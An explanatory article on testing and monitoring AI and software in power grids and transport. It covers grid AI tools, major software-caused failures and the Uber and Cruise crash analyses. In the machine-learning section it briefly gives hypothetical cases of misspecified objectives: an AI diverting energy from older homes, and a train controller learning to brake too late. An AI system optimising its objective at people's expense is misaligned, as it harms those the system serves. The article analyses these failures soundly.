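# Testing and monitoring AI in critical infrastructure: power generation, grids and transport

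## What does AI control in power and transport systems today?

Power stations, electricity grids, railways, aircraft and road vehicles all run on software, some of which is now artificial intelligence (AI). AI programs learned their behaviour from data, while older control programs follow rules that engineers wrote. A fault in either kind can open a circuit breaker, release a brake or push a turbine past its limits, so engineers test the software before use and monitor it afterwards. In 2026, most AI in the power sector forecasts or recommends, and a person or an older program takes the action, but on the road AI already steers and brakes.

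Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software, such as plant controllers and railway signalling, that monitors and controls physical equipment. Advisory AI recommends an action to a person, while closed-loop AI carries out the action itself. US, Australian and other government agencies issued joint guidance on AI in OT in December 2025.

### The layers of a control system

The lowest level of an industrial control system consists of sensors, which measure things like steam pressure, voltage or the position of a train, and actuators, which are the valves, motors, brakes and breakers that change them. Local controllers, one level up, are small, rugged computers. Many times a second, they read the sensors, compare each reading with a target value (the setpoint) and move the actuators. For example, a turbine governor opens the steam valve a little when the shaft slows.

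Supervisory systems collect readings from many local controllers and send setpoints back to them. On a grid, this system is usually SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). An energy management system uses SCADA data to estimate the state of the whole network and calculate what would happen if a given line or generator failed. Control room staff see the results and give orders from there. The United States has about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres, which take in data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, according to *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024). The top layer is the business network, which carries maintenance records, market bids and email. Operators try to keep it separate from the other layers.

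Control layers work at different speeds. Local controllers act within milliseconds to seconds, while an operator who has to read the alarms, telephone a colleague and order a switch may need minutes. The same model error therefore matters more in a lower layer, where people have less time to catch it. They have hours to notice a poor forecast of tomorrow's demand, but a poor setpoint in a turbine governor affects the shaft immediately.

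The protection system is a separate device from these layers, and it stops the process when a reading passes a limit, whatever the main controller does. On a power line it is a relay that measures current and voltage and opens a breaker if either leaves its permitted range. On a steam turbine it is an overspeed trip, which shuts off the steam. Engineers usually give the protection system its own sensors and very simple logic, so that one fault does not disable both it and the controller. This separation is also a large part of the case for using a learned controller in a plant at all.

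Safety engineers describe what these devices do in fairly standard terms. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as two trains on one stretch of track. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment and software responding correctly, such as signalling that holds the second train at a red light. A fence along the line also makes the railway safer, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to anything. Standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, according to how rarely they may fail. A *safe state* is a condition that operators can put the system into and leave it in without danger. A train standing at a signal is normally in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has none until it lands. A grid's only safe state is to be switched off completely, which protects the equipment but causes the blackout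 that operators are trying to avoid.

### Power: forecasts and advice

Forecasting is the most established use. Utilities have predicted demand and wind output with neural networks for decades, and newer models cover resources and loads that hardly existed on the grid ten years ago. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two such tools in use at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90% of the state's electric load. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, the other how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast is the average of several models, and a separate neural network produces an additional forecast for some extreme weather. These tools don't control equipment directly,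 but grid staff use forecasts to schedule generators and reserves, and a bad one can leave the grid short of power.

In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a second kind of tool, which looks for errors in the data behind its electricity prices. Its existing rule-based checks had missed some errors for more than six months. The same paper describes advising operators in an emergency, for example on which customers to disconnect, only as a potential use of language models, the technology behind chatbots. ERCOT attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining what a model has done.

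California's grid operator, CAISO, is further along. It also coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. Someone must check that the grid can spare each item. CAISO and the software company OATI built a set of language-model agents for this work. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, operators were testing the four agents one at a time in July 2025 because such systems "can hallucinate", or produce plausible falsehoods. A year later the system was in production. Khuhro, a senior vice-president at OATI, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that it analyses the next day's requests in under eight minutes each night, answers questions about operating procedures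 with citations, and monitors critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers make the final decision. His account is good evidence that the tool is in daily use, but it gives only times saved and no error rate, so it says little about how often the tool is wrong.

Most other control-room assistants are at the demonstration stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has put one online that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. Early versions covered a single substation, and this year's version also suggests basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that this eliminates hallucinations, but it presents no test results with the claim. A second EPRI assistant runs planning studies. An engineer approves a scope of work, and software agents then set up and run batches of simulations.

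Some AI tools for the grid are still research, and no control room depends on them. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* lets an operator ask for a study in ordinary language. The language model picks the analysis and explains the answer, while established grid software calculates every number. Argonne's researchers report consistently correct results with several commercial language models, but they tested the system on standard textbook grid models. Live grids are harder because measurements can be missing and switching arrangements can be unusual. Funding for such work is growing, and Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is supporting AI tools for grid operations and real-time operator support.

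The power sector uses closed-loop AI mostly where a mistake would lose money before it threatened safety. Some coal-fired stations have used neural networks since the 1990s to adjust the mix of air and fuel in the boiler, within limits that the ordinary controller enforces. Commercial software decides when some grid batteries charge and discharge, based partly on learned price forecasts. ERCOT lists using a learned controller to hold the frequency or voltage of a whole grid only as a possible application.

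### Transport: from assistance to driverless service

Among power and transport systems, learned software most often has direct control in road vehicles, where it was introduced through driver assistance. In millions of modern cars, neural networks detect lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, and the car's software brakes or steers in response. This closed-loop control is in routine use, with the driver remaining responsible.

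Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs robotaxis that carry paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel in several American cities, including Phoenix and San Francisco. Each such service has an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions it was designed for, such as particular streets, speeds and weather. Outside those conditions, the vehicle should not start the trip, or should stop if it is already moving. Other services are closer to a trial. When Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat.

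The trucking company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, after announcing that it had completed its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for one Texas motorway does not show that the system is safe on a mountain road in snow. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the cab at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

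Railways and aviation are highly automated but use little AI for control. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s on conventional programmed logic, along tracks closed to the public. Learned vision systems that look for obstacles on open lines are being tested. Airliner autopilots follow fixed control laws. Airbus landed a test aircraft with the help of image recognition in 2020, but learned flight control for passenger aircraft is still at the research stage. Airlines and railways routinely use machine learning to predict which parts will need maintenance, and its output is a recommendation to a technician.

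### How fast a grid can fail

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected some 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, and passengers were stranded on trains in both countries. AI did not cause the blackout, but the investigation is useful here because it shows, to the second, how long people or automated systems had to respond.

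A panel of 49 experts published its final report on 20 March 2026 through ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The sequence of events below comes from the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation, mostly wind and solar, disconnects in Granada |
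| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls; Spain and Portugal slip out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect |

Agora Energiewende's *The Iberian Blackout* puts the blackout at 12:33:24, while Digital Substation, a trade publication that summarised the final report, puts it at 12:33:29. Either way, the blackout came about half a minute after the first large loss. Power returned to Portugal at 00:22 the next day and to Spain at around four that morning.

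The mechanism was a feedback loop in voltage. Alternating current carries reactive power as well as the power that does useful work. Reactive power raises the voltage where equipment supplies it and lowers the voltage where equipment absorbs it. Several of the plants had been absorbing it, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose and pushed more plants past their limits. *Report reveals timeline of Iberia blackout catastrophe* (Spencer Jones, 2025) traces the Granada loss to an overvoltage protection device on a transformer that linked several renewable plants to the grid. The device was meant to protect equipment, but its activation worsened the voltage rise elsewhere on the grid.

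Spanish operators can lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect the rest in time. The automatic defences acted but could not correct the overvoltage, because they work by disconnecting customers when generation falls short, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up.

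When ENTSO-E (2026) released the panel's report on the Iberian blackout, it named oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators among the causes. An earlier Spanish government inquiry had ruled out a cyberattack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. The panel also found that many protection settings either departed from requirements or did not suit the needs of the system. Finding these two kinds of fault takes different checks. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification, and would catch a relay set to trip at a lower voltage than the rules allow. *Validation* checks whether the system does what users need in practice. A relay that matches its specification exactly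 can still fail validation if the specification has it disconnect a plant when the grid most needs that plant.

The half minute is an argument for automatic control, but not for closed-loop AI in particular. The panel described its remedies as already technically feasible, and voltage control that responds automatically at each plant needs no machine learning. Advisory AI could have helped only earlier in the day. The first significant voltage swings began at 10:30, two hours before the collapse, and a tool that recognised the pattern might have prompted someone to act, though nobody has shown that any present tool would have done so.

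New loads such as data centres leave grid operators even less time to respond. A data centre's demand can change within tens of milliseconds, according to an AZoM article about a partnership between Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services to test AI aids for grid operators. In the article, Todd Hay, a researcher at the laboratory, argues that people cannot work at such speeds and need automated tools, but the tools he describes still leave the decision to a person. If a tool waits for an operator, it will act too late for changes this fast, but if it acts by itself, operators have no time to catch its mistakes.

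## How has faulty software caused crashes and blackouts?

Conventional software contributed to blackouts and air crashes long before control rooms used machine learning. Investigators usually worked out how, so their findings are a fairly precise guide to what tests and safeguards have to catch. The faults fall into five rough groups, and several accidents belong in more than one. Monitoring can stop without anyone noticing. A program can exactly follow a specification that is wrong. A backup can contain the same fault as the main system. Thousands of identical devices can share one flaw. An update can change something its developers never considered. Machine-learning systems can fail in all of these ways, and in others specific to them.

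### Alarms that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, Canada. It cut off 61,800 MW of demand, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Nearly two hours before the blackout began, the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working.

The program contained a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes reaches shared data first. Suppose two processes each add one to a counter that stands at 10. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 12. If both read the 10 before either writes, each writes 11, and the counter ends one short. Programmers normally prevent this with a lock that makes one process wait for the other. A coding error in FirstEnergy's energy management system, made by GE, let two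 processes write to the same data at once. Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, explained in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) that the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The fault occurred only if both processes accessed the data within a window of milliseconds.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the timeline of what followed. The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, and new readings then piled up behind the stalled program. At 14:27 a high-voltage line tripped and reconnected. A neighbouring utility telephoned about it five minutes later, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the information. At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. Its software moved automatically to a backup server, with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed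 13 minutes later. Operators' screens, which normally refreshed every one to three seconds, now took up to 59 seconds at times.

FirstEnergy's IT staff got an automatic page each time a server failed. They restarted the main server at 15:08. When diagnostics showed every process running, they concluded that they had fixed it. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not check with the operators.

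By then the grid itself was failing. At 15:05 a 345-kilovolt line short-circuited through an overgrown tree while carrying only 44% of its rated load. Contact with trees disabled a second line at 15:32 and a third at 15:41, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 15:42 an operator finally told the IT staff that the alarms were missing. They discussed a full restart, which would have fixed the fault, but the operators thought the grid was too precarious to lose the information they still had. Another major line tripped just before 16:06. Within about six minutes the network had split into separate pieces.

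How much of the 2003 blackout to blame on software is disputed. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, attributed it to the decisions of people and organisations, and explicitly not to a failed alarm processor. That is fair about the trees, which FirstEnergy could have cut. But operators had nearly two hours to act and didn't use the time because they believed that no alarms meant no problems.

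### A specification that relied on one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both, a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor showed it was too high.

Boeing added the MCAS software to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the nose rise too easily in some steep manoeuvres. A wing loses lift, or stalls, if it meets the air at too steep an angle. When the measured angle grew too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal surface of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

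On the Indonesian aircraft, Lion Air flight 610, mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS began to act soon after take-off, once the crew had retracted the flaps. The captain used a switch on the control column to reverse the tail's movement, but five seconds after he released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control, about 12 minutes into the flight.

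MCAS worked as Boeing had specified, but the specification was flawed. Boeing first planned for MCAS to move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that it would work at low speed. It set no limit on how often MCAS could repeat the movement. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation and correct it within seconds, although their manual did not describe MCAS. Indonesian investigators found that, because of this assumption, Boeing rated a false activation as a less serious hazard that did not require its most rigorous failure analysis. A more rigorous analysis would have had to examine what happened when the one sensor MCAS relied on was wrong. The version that US regulators approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors, switches itself off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle becomes too large.

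### A backup with the same fault

NATS, which runs air traffic control for aircraft crossing UK airspace, has a system that reads incoming flight plans and picks out the British part of each route for controllers. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a single valid flight plan stopped both the main system and its backup within 20 seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the error step by step.

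The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route, and the European agency Eurocontrol adds more of them before it passes the plan on. The software correctly found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because Eurocontrol had added them, so they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, code DVL. The software found DVL in the original plan, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. This put the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry. The software treated this as a critical error and shut itself down, as designed, to keep false data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also shut down.

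The backup had its own power supply, its own data feed and a separate room, but it ran identical software on identical hardware. Engineers call the result a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate components at once. Separate rooms protect against fire and separate power supplies protect against a local power cut, but neither protects against an error in the program. FirstEnergy's second server failed for much the same reason, since it inherited the stalled alarm program from the first. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio. It told the review that doing so everywhere would cost too much to develop and check. Researchers have tested by experiment whether independently written programs fail independently.

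Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 at busy times. Recovery took almost six hours, partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the system again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineers did not call the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The company estimates that it found a solution within half an hour of the call. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and cost roughly £75 million to £100 million, but NATS found no flight safety incidents resulting from it.

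### One flaw across a whole fleet

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter turns into the alternating current of the grid. The inverter's software also measures the grid's frequency and disconnects the panels if the reading goes out of range. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California short-circuited a 500-kilovolt line. The fault lasted about 42 milliseconds and did not cut the supply to any solar plant, but the grid lost 1,178 MW of solar generation.

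NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of the loss to inverters misreading the grid's frequency. American grids run at 60 hertz, so the voltage rises and falls 60 times a second. The short circuit made this wave jump, and a near-instant measurement of a jumping wave can be badly wrong. The inverters calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, which would have been an emergency if correct, and their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds. The true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Inverters supplying about another 450 MW paused because the voltage had dipped, as their settings required.

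The 10-millisecond setting came from a misunderstanding. A NERC reliability standard specified the frequencies at which generators must stay connected, and its table labelled 57 hertz and below "instantaneous trip". Manufacturers thought this required plants to disconnect at those frequencies, but NERC's investigators took it to mean that plants may disconnect if they need to protect themselves.

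Grid operators hold enough spare generation to cover their largest single loss, which works if plants fail one at a time. But when plants share a design flaw, one disturbance can make many of them fail at once. Californian operators had counted eleven such losses by May 2017, once they knew what to look for. According to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), the data on the Blue Cut event covered 26 solar developments and inverters from 10 manufacturers. Manufacturers added a delay of several seconds before inverters trip on abnormal frequency, but fleet-wide losses have continued. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four in 2024, ranging from 532 to 1,046 MW, some of which also involved wind farms and batteries.

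Aircraft fleets share designs in the same way. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched nose-down without any command from its pilots. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025) reports 15 injuries and a diversion to Tampa. Four weeks later Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Radiation can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The European regulator, EASA, issued an emergency order the same day. NDTV reported that it applied to up to 6,000 aircraft, about half of all A320-family aircraft in service. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the American version of the order, required airlines to replace or modify every affected elevator aileron computer, which controls pitch and roll.

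Airbus named that computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, so its explanation for this flight is an inference. The regulators had good reason to act without proof, since every aircraft with the same software and hardware had the same weakness.

### Updates with side effects

One of the two reactors at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down for 48 hours in March 2008 after an engineer updated a computer on the plant's business network. The computer collected chemical and diagnostic data from a plant control system, and the update was meant to synchronize data between the two. The Washington Post reported that June, citing a filing with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that restarting the updated computer also reset the data on the control system. The safety systems treated the missing values as a drop in the water that cools the fuel and shut the reactor down.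 Operators separate business and control networks to prevent this kind of interference, but the engineer had not known that a restart on the business side could affect the control side.

Updates also contributed to two of the other failures. EASA (2026) states that a software update introduced the A320's sensitivity to radiation. In the UK case, the original 2018 software would not have failed on the Los Angeles flight plan, because a separate check detected nonsensical routes and sent them to staff. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the program in 2021 to support a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. NATS did not know that the check had existed until it ran further tests in June 2024, ten months after the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited the 2021 change because it considered significant new safety risks unlikely.

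A system's good record can therefore be misleading after an update. This system had run for five years without a delay, but the software that failed had been in use for only the last two.

### Why some faults became disasters

The harm from a software error depended less on the error's size than on how much time people had to respond, whether they knew about the fault, and whether the system could stop safely. A mistaken waypoint cost up to £100 million and injured nobody, while one bad sensor led to a crash that killed everyone on board an aircraft.

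*Tight coupling* means that the parts of a system affect one another so quickly or directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. On the 737 MAX, the sensor reading moved the tail with no check in between, and the Ethiopian crew had six minutes from take-off to impact. The Ohio grid was only loosely coupled for the first hour and a half. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force notes that most of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting accurate data, so operators who knew about the alarm failure could have checked the grid screen by screen. FirstEnergy could also have set up an alarm for the loss of the alarm system, but it had none. Once the last lines overloaded, the grid became tightly coupled and nobody could have intervened.

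Missing information was also decisive in the Lion Air crash. The evening before, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They cut power to the motor that moves the tail, adjusted it by hand and landed. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots knew about MCAS and cut the power too, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

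NATS's system stored four hours of flight plans as a buffer, so controllers still had data for most of the aircraft they were handling while their colleagues limited new departures. The stored data went out of date as flights changed course or speed, and the first limits came in after two and a half hours. Stopping the software, rather than letting it continue with a route that might be wrong, disrupted flights but kept false information away from controllers.

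The protection system at Hatch worked, although it acted on bad data. It could not distinguish missing values from missing water, and shutting the reactor down was the cautious response to either. MCAS also acted on bad data, but an aircraft in flight has no safe state comparable to a reactor that is shut down with its cooling running. A design that responds to any doubtful reading with a drastic action suits machines that can shut down safely, but it can be lethal in those that must keep operating.

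Automatic protection can also harm a larger system while it protects a device, as it did in the Iberian blackout. The Blue Cut inverters disconnected as a protective measure when there was no emergency, and spare generation elsewhere restored the frequency in about seven minutes. NERC's simulations suggested that a single fault could drop the voltage at some 7,200 MW of inverters below the level at which most of them paused, so the outcome was mild partly because little solar power happened to be exposed.

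### Which tests would have found the faults

For each failure, a specific test would probably have found the fault, although companies responsible for failed software often argue that no reasonable test would have. Unum told The Register that GE tested exhaustively and that its system had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. NATS made a similar argument about its software, which had processed over 15 million flight plans.

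| Failure | Where the fault lay | Test likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy alarms, 2003 | Code | Heavy alarm traffic with deliberate delays between processes |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Specification | Simulator flights with a false sensor reading and an unprepared crew |
| UK flight plans, 2023 | Code, and the design of the backup | A flight plan with a repeated waypoint code |
| Solar inverters, 2016 | Specification | A recorded line fault played into a real inverter |
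| Airbus A320, 2025 | A software update | Deliberate corruption of stored data |
| Hatch, 2008 | An unexamined link between two systems | A restart of the updated computer while connected to a copy of the control system |

GE's claim that more testing might not have found the fault is the most persuasive. Its engineers eventually reproduced the race condition in a laboratory by slowing the program down while feeding it alarms, but this took about eight weeks even though they knew a fault existed. The alarm software had around a million lines of code, and a tester who didn't know about the fault would not have known where to put the delays. Tom Kropp of EPRI agreed that some faults will always escape testing. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, replied that developers were ignoring known methods for designing robust software. Neumann has a point about race conditions,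 because a reviewer can look for shared data without a lock and does not need to guess the timing that causes a failure.

NATS is right that the failure needed six separate attributes in one flight plan and that nobody could test every combination, but its argument is weaker because its own design guide described how the software should handle the route. A tester could have checked that rule directly without predicting the Los Angeles flight. The manufacturer missed the rule when it wrote the code, and tests against the formal requirements did not cover it because NATS had not turned each step of the guide into a formal requirement. The review panel expected both companies to have caught the omission and recommended that NATS examine how it assures its software.

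Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should not have let the same flight plan go to the backup system after it had stopped the primary. Both systems behaved as their designers intended, so both would have passed verification. MCAS would have passed too, because its specification called for one sensor and unlimited repeat activations. Finding faults like these takes validation in realistic conditions, or an analysis of what happens when each input is wrong.

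Certification made the inverter fault more likely. American electrical rules required solar developers to buy inverters certified to a standard for small generators on local networks. That standard favoured quick disconnection, but large plants on the transmission grid needed to stay connected through brief faults, so a certified inverter could be wrong for the grid it served. The problem became clear only when manufacturers fed the voltage recorded during the fire into their own inverters, and one model again calculated a frequency far below the true one.

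## What new kinds of failure does machine learning bring?

In most of the failures above, investigators eventually found a specific fault, such as a missing lock in the code or a specification that relied on one sensor. A machine-learning system can fail without such a fault, because engineers write only the code that trains the model, not the rules it ends up following.

During training, a program runs the model on a large set of examples, such as camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians. It compares the model's output with the correct answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the average error. Those numbers determine how the model responds to new data, so the model can give a wrong answer even when the code runs exactly as written, and a reviewer cannot find the reason by reading the code.

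### How a model fails without a coding error

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Demand forecasts rely on past links between electricity use and the weather, the hour and the day of the week. When lockdowns closed offices and factories in spring 2020, those links changed within days, and several grid operators' models predicted too much demand. Distribution shift would also occur if a pedestrian detector trained on images of sunny Arizona streets were used in a snowstorm.

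Rare cases are a problem even if the world doesn't change, because training reduces the *average* error. Suppose that ten images in a million show a truck lying on its side. A model that gets only those ten wrong is still 99.999% accurate, so training does little to correct it. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a hypothetical case in the power sector where AI makes erratic decisions during a natural disaster because little in its training data resembled the disaster. A real rare case occurred in 2023, when another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi.

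A model may also rely on a misleading cue, a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. In one hypothetical case, a model could learn to predict transformer failure from the number of oil samples, because engineers take more samples from transformers they already suspect. It would then miss a failing transformer that nobody had suspected. In another hypothetical case, most people in a set of railway track images might be maintenance staff in orange vests, and a detector that learned to detect orange could miss a trespasser in dark clothes. Testing on more images from the same source would not reveal the problem, since the cue works there too.

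Other failures start with the objective, the quantity a model is trained to increase or reduce. If engineers leave out something that matters, the model may make it worse to improve the objective. RAND gives the hypothetical example of AI that diverts energy away from older, less efficient homes because this improves the performance of the grid as a whole. Similarly, hypothetical software that learns to drive a metro train might be rewarded for punctuality and low energy use but not for keeping a margin when braking. It could learn to brake as late as possible on dry rails, and the train would then stop too late on wet ones.

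Machine learning models can be confidently wrong partly because of how they calculate probabilities. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, usually gives each category a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*. The formula raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so an input that belongs to none of the categories still gets a label, sometimes with a high probability. For example, a hypothetical model that has only the categories lightning, fallen trees and equipment failure could label a new kind of voltage oscillation as lightning with a probability of 94%. Uber's test car in Tempe had a related fault in 2018, because its software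 planned around each new label as if it were final, although the label kept changing.

Language models can produce plausible but false output because they write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. For example, a control-room assistant might list the steps for isolating a power line and include a breaker from a different substation. An assistant for aircraft mechanics might give a believable but wrong figure for how tightly to fasten a bolt. Citations can help people catch these errors, but only if someone checks the cited sources.

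### Uber in Tempe: a label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, according to a timeline from the car's data in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

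| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
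| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what objects with that label usually do. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

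At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was directly in the car's path and steering around her was no longer possible. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. It was doing 39 mph just before it hit her.

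Developers normally train classifiers like this one on labelled examples, but discarding the history and delaying the brakes were ordinary design decisions. An uncertain label became dangerous because the rest of the software depended on stable labels. The NTSB, however, gave the probable cause as the inattention of the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

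Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence that the new version would work in other situations, because the developers already knew which scene it had to handle.

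### Cruise in San Francisco: a collision the car misjudged

On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against a signal as two cars accelerated towards her. One was a Nissan with a human driver, and the other was an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. She walked across the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, ran over her and stopped. It then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet.

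The most detailed technical account is a partly redacted analysis that Cruise (2024) commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on the same material but was more critical. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) calls such problems functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system worked as designed but the design was not good enough for the situation.

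Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict where people and vehicles would go. The model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the robotaxi's lane before the robotaxi reached her, so it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing in front of it, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. Nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. But the planning software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other.

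After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi recognised her only intermittently. It detected something in the road and began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided her. Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take more than a second to react. Koopman replies that companies promote these vehicles as reacting faster than people. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, which partly supports Koopman. She had only just landed in the lane at that moment, so the robotaxi would have had to react instantly. But the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds earlier, and the robotaxi would not have needed instant reactions if it had slowed down in response to that crash.

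The dragging is harder to excuse. The robotaxi's software worked out where a collision had occurred from its last record of the object's position. Just before impact, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly concluded that she was beside the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but an error in its digital map kept the software from recognising this. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before any remote staff could assess the scene.

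The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped again only because the software detected a mismatch in wheel speeds, caused by her body interfering with a wheel. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

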